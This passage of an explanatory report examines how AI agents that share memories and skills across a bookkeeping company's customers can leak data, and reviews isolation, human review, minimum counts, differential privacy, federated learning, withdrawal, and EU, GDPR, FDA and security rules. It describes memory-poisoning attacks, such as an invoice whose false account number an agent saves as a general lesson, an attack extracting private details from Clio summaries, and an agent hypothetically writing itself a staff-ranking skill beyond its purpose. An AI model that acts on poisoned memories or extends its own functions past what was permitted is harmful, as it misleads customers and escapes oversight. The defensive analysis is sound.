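With $t = 0.72$, which is within the table's range, and $f = 0.01$, only 42% of the positive answers would be correct if 1% of the guesses were true. If half of the guesses were true, 99% of the positive answers would be correct. A rival who already suspects that the bakery paid its rent late could therefore become almost certain. If the statement could only have come from the bakery, a positive answer would also reveal that the bakery took part in the pool.

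These tests used old models (GPT-4o in the first and a seven-billion-parameter model in the membership test), so current models might refuse more of the requests. But a shared skill folder can expose data without any attack. If every customer's agent loads the skill and customers can read their agent's files, they can read the supplier's name.

Accidental leaks can be rare in a careful system. Wang and colleagues checked whether private facts they had planted for one user turned up in memory that other users could read. Three of the four versions of MIXUA had no leaks in about 18,000 checks each, and the other version had four leaks. Personal preferences, such as how a user likes a document laid out, turned up in other users' memories in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. The private-fact checks looked for planted facts, so they provide good evidence about copying but little evidence about inference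 or membership.

Deleting the bakery's original record may not remove its copies. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may already have put the same information into summaries, caches and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning for search). If the bakery stopped being a customer and asked the company to erase everything, the company would have to find these copies as well as the statement.

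### Has this happened in real products?

An AI product can expose one customer's data to another without having learned from it. In March 2023, a bug in a caching library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI reported that the bug may also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. This was an ordinary access fault, in which the software returned stored data to the wrong person.

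Learning was the more likely cause in an earlier case in South Korea. Scatter Lab built a chatbot called Lee Luda from private messages that people had submitted to its other apps. It suspended the chatbot in January 2021 after complaints, including that some replies contained what looked like real people's names and addresses. The country's privacy regulator fined the company that April.

These cases show that the repair depends on the cause. OpenAI could stop further exposure by fixing the bug, but a company whose product has learned from private data also has to remove that data from whatever the product learned. Neither case involved an agent that wrote skills for other customers, so they don't show how often shared skills leak.

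### Can one customer's bad lesson reach everyone?

A shared pool can pass mistakes to customers as well as leak their private data. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a hospital-records agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When another user asks about last year and means the calendar year, the agent applies the first user's definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

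The researchers wrote ordinary instructions like this one and tested their effect on later tasks that the agent could otherwise do correctly. In three sets of tests, these instructions caused errors in 57% to 71% of later runs. Those rates don't show how often this would happen in normal use, because the researchers chose instructions that could cause errors and paired them with related tasks. They also used GPT-4o, and a newer model might reply with a clarifying question.

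The bookkeeping company would face the same problem with financial years. "The year ends in March" is correct for the bakery but wrong for most of the company's other customers. Removing identifying details can make this worse, because a filter that deletes "for this bakery" to protect the customer's privacy also deletes the condition that made the rule correct.

Cleaning the text before saving it can help, but it may miss rules that are built into code. When Yang, Li and colleagues had a model remove local rules from saved exchanges, the rate of spoiled runs fell from 57% to 6% in a workplace chat system. In one set of hospital records, where the agent also saved its code, the rate fell only from 71% to 33%.

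A hostile customer could exploit the pool. Yang, Li and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker planted bad records in a shared memory by asking only ordinary questions, and the agent later used those records when serving someone else. The dishonest supplier wouldn't need to be a customer. It could send its invoice to many firms, and only one firm's agent would have to save the false account number as a general lesson.

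Pooling makes both the chance of a bad lesson and its effects larger for each customer. Suppose each of 5,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a seriously harmful lesson in a given month. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{5000} \approx 0.39$$

If the agents learn separately, that lesson affects one customer. If the company shares every lesson automatically, it could affect all 5,000.

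To remove the lesson, the company would need a record of where it came from. That record would also show who contributed what, which is the information a membership attack is meant to reveal. The company would therefore have to keep the record where neither customers nor their agents can read it.

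## Which methods let agents learn across customers and keep their data apart?

The methods below are ordered roughly from the strictest, where nothing leaves a customer's account, to the loosest, where every customer's data helps to train one model. The fix for the swapped bank columns is a useful test case because about 200 of the bookkeeping company's 5,000 customers could benefit from it without knowing what the bakery pays for flour.

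### Separate memories for every customer

The strictest method gives each customer its own memory and skill folder and does not change the model's weights. When an agent looks for notes, the software searches only those of the customer the agent is serving. *AIM* (2026), a memory design for systems with many users, builds this rule into the search index. A search therefore cannot return another user's private notes, even if a model would have failed to recognise them as private.

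Data can also leave through subagents and messages. In Agent libOS, as Zhang describes it, data keeps its customer's label when one agent passes it to another, and the receiving agent needs permission to accept data with that label. An agent therefore can't remove the label from the bakery's statement by asking a subagent to summarise it.

A bug in the software that enforces isolation can expose one customer's data to another, as the ChatGPT caching bug showed. But the company can easily test isolation by planting a unique phrase in one account and searching for it from the others.

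Agents with private memory can't use one another's fixes. In the MIXUA experiment, private memory raised the pass rate by less than half as much as a single shared memory did.

Even with isolation, the company itself can still learn. An engineer could open an account at the bank, export a statement of invented transactions and let an agent find the problem there. The resulting skill couldn't contain a customer's data, because none went into it. This works for faults that the company hears about and can reproduce, but not for those that depend on a customer's real history.

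### Sharing inside one organisation

Many customers are organisations whose staff want to share what their agents learn. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), multi-agent frameworks either share all memory, which leaks private information, or keep each agent's memory separate, which stops knowledge from spreading.

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose something in between. Their design, from the consulting company Accenture, works like this:

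1. After a task, a model turns the record into short notes for the user's private memory and for a shared one. Its instructions can tell it to remove or reword private details first.
2. The software attaches a permanent record of origin to each note, with the time, the user, the agents that contributed and the resources they used, such as a database.
3. When an agent later searches the memory, the software compares that record with the permissions in force at that moment.

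An agent $a$ working for user $u$ at time $t$ may read note $m$ only if

$$A(m) \subseteq A(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad R(m) \subseteq R(a,t)$$

Here $A(m)$ is the set of agents that helped write the note, and $A(u,t)$ is the set of agents the user may use. $R(m)$ is the set of resources used to write the note, and $R(a,t)$ is the set of resources the agent may use.

Suppose one of the bookkeeping company's customers is a hotel chain. Only agents with access to both payroll and bank records can read a note based on both. If the chain takes away an agent's access to payroll, the agent can no longer read the note, because the software checks permissions each time an agent tries to read it.

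In one test, five simulated users asked questions about news articles. When half of their questions overlapped, sharing memories cut calls to outside resources by up to 61%, with about the same accuracy as keeping memories separate. In another test, the researchers granted permissions in stages and then withdrew them, and agents used only the resources open to them at the time.

This is good evidence that the software enforced its lists, but weaker evidence about privacy, because it covers which resources the agents called and not what the shared notes contained. The rule also doesn't depend on who contributed a note. If a manager types a secret into a request, colleagues with the same permissions could read it in a shared note unless the model removed it. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may sometimes breach the policy.

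A simpler safeguard is to store less. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes shared workspaces that keep settings, generated code and version history, but never conversations or logs of tool calls. A colleague can load a workspace and run it on new data. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it but not change the original. The bank fix would suit this format because code that swaps two columns doesn't need to include a real row from a statement.

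However, the rule for reading notes would block almost all sharing between customers. The agent learned the fix from the bakery's statement, so the note lists that statement as a resource. No other customer's agent may open the statement, so none may read the note. Before the company can share the fix, a person or a program has to decide that the note no longer counts as the bakery's data.

### Removing private details and asking a person to check

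The most direct way to decide whether a note can be shared across customers is to clean it and have a person read it. The agent drafts a general rule without examples, a filter removes names, amounts and account numbers, and a program merges duplicates. A reviewer then approves or rejects the result before it enters the shared folder.

This method has no mathematical guarantee, and the reviewer needs information that isn't in the draft. A rule for "bakeries that use Example Bank and end their year in March" looks harmless if the reviewer doesn't know that only one customer fits. The company should therefore show the reviewer how many customers meet each condition. It should also show which words the filter removed, because the rule may be wrong without them.

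The best available evidence comes from research on how people use chatbots. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave three outside research groups summaries of Claude conversations. Its staff read every summary first and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, some because they described ways around Claude's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

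Anthropic then gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the data, but they couldn't. They did link one summary to a popular open-source project, because the summary repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. A shared bookkeeping skill could reveal its source in the same way if it kept the wording of an accountant's private instructions.

The result doesn't show how well human review works alone, because every summary also had to cover a minimum number of users. The pilot also left out business accounts, where a single phrase may be more revealing.

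If each of the 5,000 customers' agents proposed two lessons a month and a reviewer spent five minutes on each lesson, review would take more than 800 hours a month, or about five full-time jobs. Merging duplicate lessons first would reduce that time.

### Sharing only what many customers have in common

A company can also require that a lesson come from many customers before anyone shares it. An early example of a minimum count is Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

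1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

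Counting accounts as well as conversations prevents one busy customer from filling a group alone. Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include anything that would identify a 15-person business, so their definition would cover details that identify most bakeries.

Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries.

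But Tamkin and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later showed, using a local copy of Clio, that outsiders could plant conversations and recover private details from the summaries. The model checking the summaries flagged none of these leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, partly because outsiders don't know in advance which period a study will cover. The bookkeeping company couldn't rely on that defence, since it would share lessons all year. The cost of setting up fake business customers would give it some protection.

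Simple arithmetic can also reveal information that a minimum count is meant to hide. Suppose the company sets the minimum at 15 customers, and a fix disappears from the shared folder in the week the bakery closes its account. A rival could conclude that the bakery was one of the 15. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which 70% of a group of 100 conversations are rated "low" frustration and 29% "medium". If "high" is the only other category, the remaining conversation must be "high".

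### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding random noise to the result. The noise makes every possible release almost as likely as it would have been if any one customer had never joined.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ by one customer, including everything that customer's agents have ever done. A release method $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

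$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 ($e$) times as likely with the bakery's data as without it.

This also limits membership attacks. A rival who thinks there is a 50% chance that the bakery contributed could become at most 73% sure after seeing the release. An attack with a 1% false alarm rate could detect at most 2.7% of real contributors, compared with at least 45% in the tests on unprotected memory. These limits hold for any attack, whatever else the rival knows.

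#### A worked example

Suppose the company counts how many customers' agents have found each pattern, such as the swapped columns. It adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and releases the pattern if the total reaches 15. If each customer may add at most $k$ patterns, the scale of the noise is $b = k/\varepsilon$, and the noise reaches a positive number $x$ with probability

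$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x/b}$$

With one pattern per customer and $\varepsilon = 1$, a pattern from a single customer needs noise of at least 14, which has a probability of $0.5e^{-14}$, or about 4 in 10 million.

If each customer may add five patterns, the noise has to hide all five, so its scale rises to 5. A pattern from only one customer then passes with probability $0.5e^{-14/5}$, or about 3%. A customer with five such patterns would have about a 14% chance that at least one passes. To bring the risk for each pattern back to 4 in 10 million, the company would have to raise the threshold to 71, because $(71-1)/5 = 14$.

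The table shows how likely the company is to release a pattern under each rule.

| Customers with the pattern | One pattern each, threshold 15 | Five each, threshold 15 | Five each, threshold 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004% | 3% | 0.00004% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 18% | 0.0003% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 82% | 0.002% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The fix for the swapped columns passes under every rule, but a fix that 40 customers need almost never passes the threshold of 71. Limiting each customer to one pattern means that an agent that has found five fixes can report only one of them, so the count for the swapped columns might fall well below 200.

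These figures apply to releasing a pattern's name without its exact count. If the names come from customers' data, a name that only one customer could have supplied would reveal that customer's presence. The allowance $\delta$ has to cover the small chance of such a release. The company could avoid this risk by listing the possible patterns in advance, but it would then miss any problem that nobody had expected.

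#### The wording needs its own protection

The noise protects only the choice of which pattern to release. If the company released the swapped-columns pattern and then published the bakery's own skill file, the file could reveal the flour supplier's name, even though 200 customers had the same problem.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a differentially private system, modelled on Clio, that also protects the wording of summaries. The system groups conversations with a private method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips the small ones. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final summary receives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts, so it can't repeat a detail from the conversations. Further processing of a differentially private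 result can't weaken the privacy guarantee if it uses no more private data.

For the bank, keywords such as "Example Bank", "money columns" and "swapped" might be enough for a model to write a usable skill. A few keywords wouldn't be enough for a complicated fix, so the company could reproduce the problem in its own test account or have a person review a draft based on customers' files. With a reviewed draft, the formal guarantee would cover the choice of pattern but not the text.

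#### Repeated releases

Under the simplest accounting, the epsilons of separate releases add up. A customer who contributes to twelve monthly releases at $\varepsilon = 1$ has a total $\varepsilon$ of 12. The bound is then $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, which guarantees almost nothing, although the real leak may be much smaller.

To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would have to use $\varepsilon = 1/12$ each month. With one pattern per customer, the noise scale would be 12, and the threshold would have to be 169 to keep the same risk for a pattern from only one customer. The swapped-columns pattern, found at 200 customers, would still pass about 96% of the time.

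Four rounds of counting a year would lower the threshold to 57, and more refined accounting can also give a smaller total privacy loss. A pattern that has passed once can stay in the shared folder without further privacy loss, because only new rounds of counting add to the total.

#### How much usefulness does it cost?

Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of a similar system without formal privacy. Urania covered 72% of the other system's topics at its weakest privacy setting and 8% at its strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting used an epsilon of 2 for grouping and another 1 for keywords, so its total was higher than in the worked example.

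A model that compared pairs of summaries chose the private one 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored each summary separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so neither described individual conversations well.

Results can be better with far more data and broader questions. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The study kept the total epsilon at or below 0.04, with a delta of 0, and dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. It could still describe hundreds of uses, from logo design to floor plans, although the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language in people's requests.

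Both projects protect a single conversation, not a person's full history. If a customer had 50 conversations in the data, the bound for all 50 would be 50 times as large, so an epsilon of 0.04 would become 2. The bookkeeping company should protect the whole customer from the start, because its agents may handle hundreds of the bakery's documents a year. It also has only 5,000 customers, so it has much less data in which to hide each one.

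### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the customers' records in one place:

1. The provider sends every customer's system a copy of the model.
2. Each system trains its copy on the customer's own data.
3. It sends back the changed weights, but not the data.
4. The provider averages the changes and sends out the new model.

If customer $i$ has $n_i$ training examples out of a total of $N$, and training on them produces weights $w_i$, the usual average is

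$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,w_i$$

The method guarantees only that the raw records stay where they are. The changed weights can still reveal something about the data that produced them, and the finished model may repeat private text. Secure aggregation can hide individual contributions by letting the provider learn only their sum, and differential privacy can limit what the final model reveals. Liu and colleagues suggest combining such techniques in future work, because Urania protects the published summaries but not the conversations that the provider collects to make them.

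Federated learning would be of little use to the bookkeeping company. It already holds its customers' statements on its own servers, and it can record the swapped columns in a text file without any training. The method makes more sense for agents that run on customers' own machines.

Those agents could also keep their data local and still contribute to a count. Each would report whether it had found a given pattern, but would sometimes give the wrong answer at random, so no single report would prove anything. This protects customers even from the provider, but it needs far more noise than if the provider collected true answers and added the noise itself. With 5,000 customers and an epsilon of 1 for one yes-or-no question, the estimated count would typically be off by about 68, instead of less than 2. The problem that 200 customers share would still stand out, but one that 40 customers share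 could easily go unnoticed.

### What do AI companies do now?

Products such as Claude Code and Hermes mainly share skills within one organisation, but AI companies do combine data from different customers to study how people use their products. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* says that Clio is now called Anthropic Insights and that the company's own teams also use it. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says the tool gives employees no access to raw conversations. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

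Annamalai and colleagues report that OpenAI uses fixed categories instead of free-text summaries and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Fixed categories are less likely to let private details through, but they can't describe a problem that isn't on the list. Google's Urania comes closest to a formal privacy guarantee.

Training is a looser form of shared learning. For the part of its pilot that studied Claude Code, Anthropic used data only from consumer users who had agreed to let it improve its models with their data. The pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

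These usage studies inform staff, researchers and the public, whereas the bookkeeping company's shared lessons would go straight into agents that edit other firms' books. A lesson that passes a privacy check therefore still needs to pass the tests for ordinary performance and safety.

### Who helps the customer with rare needs?

Minimum counts favour customers with common problems. If only three customers use a small credit union, a fix for its export files would be released about 3 times in a million in the worked example. For a provider with 5,000 customers, a threshold of 15 excludes any problem that affects fewer than 0.3% of them. For a provider with 500 customers, it would exclude anything below 3%, so a small provider can share much less than a large one.

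*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), another differentially private system from Google researchers, offers a partial solution. It sorts conversations into categories and subcategories. It first keeps the categories common enough to pass a noisy threshold. A model then uses these and its general knowledge to suggest categories that may be missing.

These suggestions reveal nothing new about individual customers, and the system can then sort the remaining conversations into the suggested categories. On a public collection of chatbot conversations, SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier private method at answering questions with definite answers. That gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the suggestions helped with rare categories.

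For the bookkeeping company, a model could suggest a category such as "statements from credit unions", but it probably couldn't guess that one credit union swaps its columns. Guo and colleagues' rewriting experiment showed that unusual details like this are what a model is least likely to supply.

A more general lesson could help more. Agents at many banks may have learned that the columns in an export file can be swapped, and that checking the closing balance reveals the error. The company can count how often agents learned this across all banks and share the lesson widely. An agent at the credit union would still have to run the check, but it would know what to check.

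Failing that, the company could reproduce the problem in a test account, or ask one of the three customers for permission to share its fix. The customer should read the exact text before agreeing. Its consent might not be enough, because a price in the text might also be confidential to the supplier.

### How does the company withdraw a lesson when a customer leaves?

When a customer leaves, the company can delete that customer's folder and any copies if it kept the agent's memories of each customer separate. Lessons shared across customers are harder to withdraw, and the right response depends on how the company produced them.

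| Basis of the shared lesson | What the company can do | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's reviewed note | Find it through its record of origin, then remove it or derive it again from a test account | Other skills may have copied it |
| A minimum count | Leave the customer out of the next count | A sudden withdrawal can reveal who left |
| A differentially private count | Keep the released pattern and delete the customer's underlying data | Wording from a customer's file needs separate treatment |
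| Training | Retrain without the customer's data | High cost, and other models may derive from the old one |

With a plain minimum count, the company shouldn't withdraw a lesson on the day its number of contributors falls from 15 to 14, because that would show the other customers that someone who had just left was a contributor. If the company recounts on a fixed schedule instead, the change is harder to interpret, since several customers may have joined or left between counts.

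When a customer leaves, differential privacy gives the company a good reason to keep a pattern learned partly from that customer's data. The pattern would have been almost as likely to be released without that customer. Replacing it with a new noisy count would add to the total epsilon for everyone who remained. A contract or law may still require the company to delete the pattern.

Records of where a lesson came from help only if they also cover the skills that other customers' agents have built on it. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing everything that derives from a bad or withdrawn lesson, or on whether the repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. Most of the work they reviewed deals with keeping harmful material out or containing it.

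*GateMem* (2026) tests one part of the problem by measuring whether agents with shared memory stay useful, respect access rules and stop revealing information after someone asks them to delete it. These aims were consistently in tension across 91 long scenarios with several users, so an agent that remembers well may be more likely to reveal information it was asked to delete.

The company can make withdrawal easier by keeping shared skills in a separate, read-only folder. Customers' agents could use those skills but not edit them, and the harness could record when an agent based a new skill on a shared one. The company could rebuild the shared folder every quarter from current customers' data. The next rebuild after a customer left would remove its contribution, and the company could use the record to find private skills that still needed checking.

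## What do laws and standards require?

Under product law, someone usually checks a product once, and its maker can then sell many copies. If an agent later rewrites its instructions or adds tools, it may no longer be the product that passed the check. Under both the EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical software, the treatment of such a change depends partly on whether the maker planned for it. In data protection law, the main question about shared learning is whose purpose it serves.

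### When does a changed system count as a new one?

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and some AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only keeps the bakery's books probably isn't high-risk, but it would be if it also ranked job applicants.

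Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) as a change after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

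Article 43(4) requires a new assessment for a substantially modified system, even if only its current user will keep using it (European Commission, *Article 43*). The explanatory *Recital 128* treats the modified system as a new one (European Commission).

None of this depends on whether the model's weights have changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) lists new tools, agent scaffolding (part of the harness) and revised system prompts among the changes that may affect compliance. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same.

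Most small edits would still not count as substantial. Under the EU's general test for products, as CERRE summarises it, a change is substantial if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so requires new protection. If a recruitment agent saved a note that the manager prefers short summaries, that change would probably not be substantial, but writing itself a tool for judging applicants from video recordings probably would be. CERRE considers a change similar to adding the video tool likely to be substantial when a person makes it.

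#### Who is responsible for a change the agent makes?

Under Article 25, a customer or other third party becomes a system's provider and takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. This rule is hard to apply when nobody decided on the change. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has access to payroll and writes a skill that ranks the bakery's staff by output. Evaluating workers is a high-risk purpose, but neither the bakery nor the bookkeeping company chose it.

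CERRE argues that Article 25 doesn't suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines help to classify the system, but don't settle whether the bakery or the bookkeeping company is responsible. The bookkeeping company could avoid the problem by letting the agent use payroll data only for payroll.

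### Can a provider get future changes approved in advance?

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description could plausibly include saving skills as well as updating weights.

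Other duties still apply to a system that learns. Article 15 requires its provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later decisions. Article 12 requires logs that help identify a possible substantial modification, so a provider would find it hard to defend an agent that changed itself without leaving a record.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI software asks for three parts:

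- a description of the specific changes the maker plans
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they affect one another

For example, the maker of software that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The protocol could require a separate set of test images and allow release only if the new version finds at least as many fractures as the authorised one, with no more false alarms. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application to release an update that follows it.

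| Question | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the plan? | For most Annex III purposes, the provider itself | The FDA |
| What happens to a change within the plan? | It needs no new assessment | It needs no new submission |
| What happens to a change outside it? | It needs a new assessment if it is a substantial modification | It usually needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

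The statute and the terms of an authorised plan are binding, while the FDA's guidance contains only recommendations. None of these would apply to bookkeeping software.

### Do such plans suit open-ended agents?

A change plan works well when the maker can describe future changes, but an agent writes skills partly because nobody knows what it will need. The bookkeeping company, for example, couldn't have listed "Example Bank swaps its columns" in advance.

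It could, however, have described a type of change. A plan might let the agent save skills that reorder the columns of a bank file, provided that they need no new permissions and produce the right balances on old statements. The plan would set the limits and tests in advance and leave only the details to the agent. That seems to fit the purpose of the EU exception, although it's unclear whether regulators would accept it. A plan that allowed "any skill that improves results" would specify almost nothing. The FDA prefers a limited number of specific changes, which would make such a plan even harder to get authorised.

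CERRE says providers can choose how broadly to write the first assessment. A broad one costs more to test but leaves more room for later changes. Its paper describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and passes the score to others that advise on anaesthesia and watch for deterioration. The maker of the first system improves its accuracy under an approved plan. The other systems then receive scores they were not tested on and may perform worse, though nobody has changed them. Changing a shared skill could cause the same problem if other agents rely on its output.

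A plan also doesn't prevent slow decline through many small updates, none of them substantial on its own. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodically checking the accumulated changes, which would resemble a comparison with a fixed baseline, but warns that this would add to providers' work.

General-purpose agents are harder still because most have never had a conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare them with. When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification.

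### When do the AI Act's rules apply?

The high-risk rules are law but don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended Article 113 so that they apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market on the relevant date falls under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. According to Recital 39, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged.

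It is unclear how this applies to agents that change themselves. An agent could lose its exemption by learning a new skill if that counts as a change of design, but if it doesn't, a recruitment agent sold in November 2027 could rewrite much of its configuration and remain exempt. It is probably sensible to treat learning within limits the provider built in as part of the original design, and a tool that gives the agent a new function as a change to it. The recital also leaves unclear whether 5,000 copies with different skills are still the same "type and model".

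The amendments mention "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. The code helps determine which bodies are qualified to assess an agent, but it does not limit what the agent may change.

### May a company use one customer's data to help others?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to agents that handle personal data, and the EU left it in place when it amended the AI Act. The GDPR protects information about identifiable people rather than companies. The bakery's wage records are personal data, and so is its landlord's name if the landlord is a person. The price one company charges another for flour generally isn't, though a contract may make it confidential.

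Three rules matter most for shared learning:

- **Purpose:** Article 5(1)(b) requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them.
- **Instructions:** Article 28(3)(a) requires a processor, which handles data on another organisation's behalf, to act only on that organisation's documented instructions.
- **Erasure:** Article 17 gives people a right to have their data deleted in certain cases. Article 28(3)(g) also requires a processor to delete or return the data when its service ends, unless the law requires it to keep a copy.

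The bakery decides why its records are needed, so it is normally the controller and the bookkeeping company its processor. The bakery uploaded its statement to have its own books kept, so if the company uses the statement to improve a product for others, it may be pursuing a purpose of its own. Article 28(10) treats a processor that decides the purpose and means of processing as a controller. The company would then need its own legal basis and have to meet a controller's other duties, such as informing the people concerned.

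The company could instead ask the bakery to authorise shared lessons in their contract. That would help the company comply with the rule on instructions, but the bakery can't waive its employees' rights for them. The bakery would still need a lawful reason to let the company use those employees' data this way.

The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous information, so the company could keep and share a rule such as "swap the two money columns". But producing the rule from the bakery's records is still processing, so the company needs permission for that step even if the finished skill contains no personal data. The GDPR sets no minimum number of customers or value of $\varepsilon$ at which a shared lesson becomes anonymous, so minimum counts and differential privacy can support a claim of anonymity but can't prove it on their own.

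Training on customers' records makes erasure harder. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying people from it, or of extracting their data through prompts, is insignificant. Regulators can order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully.

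#### What do providers promise business customers?

Contracts can be stricter than the law, and they protect business secrets as well as personal data. The major providers' standard terms in 2025 already restricted learning from business customers, but in different words:

| Provider | Standard business terms in 2025 | Would they clearly cover a shared text skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training of models on customer content | No |
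| Google Cloud | No training or fine-tuning of AI models on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction | No |
| OpenAI | No use of customer content to develop or improve its services unless the customer agrees | Yes |

A promise not to train models does not cover shared skills, because sharing a skill changes no weights. Other clauses, such as those on confidentiality and data processing, might cover them. OpenAI's broader wording would apply whether what was learned is stored in weights or in a text file.

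These promises bind the company that supplies the model. They don't stop the bookkeeping company from combining its own customers' records, so the bakery needs a separate promise from the bookkeeping company. That promise should mention memory, skills and instructions as well as training.

### What do the security standards recommend?

The guidance below is mostly voluntary, although a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

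MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques includes *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081), which covers changes to system prompts, knowledge sources and the settings of connected tools. MITRE warns that such changes can outlast a single agent, reach every agent that shares the configuration, and turn off the requirement for human approval. The entry describes attacks and doesn't specify which changes a company should allow. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, connects defences to attacks through the digital objects an attack affects, but it doesn't yet link this technique to any.

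OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In the bookkeeping example, the dishonest invoice that becomes a saved rule is "memory and context poisoning", and a malicious skill from a registry is a supply chain risk. The list also covers misuse of an agent's identity and privileges. It is a good checklist for attacks, but it is less useful when an agent applies a harmless-looking lesson too broadly.

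The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been developing guidance for AI agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing them, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards and proposed work on agents' identity and authorisation. Its older catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is already relevant. The catalogue's control on configuration changes, CM-3, requires an organisation to decide which changes it will control, review them, approve or reject them, and keep records. It was written for changes by people but doesn't require the proposer to be human. US federal agencies must apply it to systems where a failure would have a moderate or high impact, and private companies can use it voluntarily.

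Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access, requiring human approval at important points, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. Like the other guidance, it would support stricter controls on a skill that makes payments than on a note about spelling.

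### Would proposed limits on self-improvement cover these changes?

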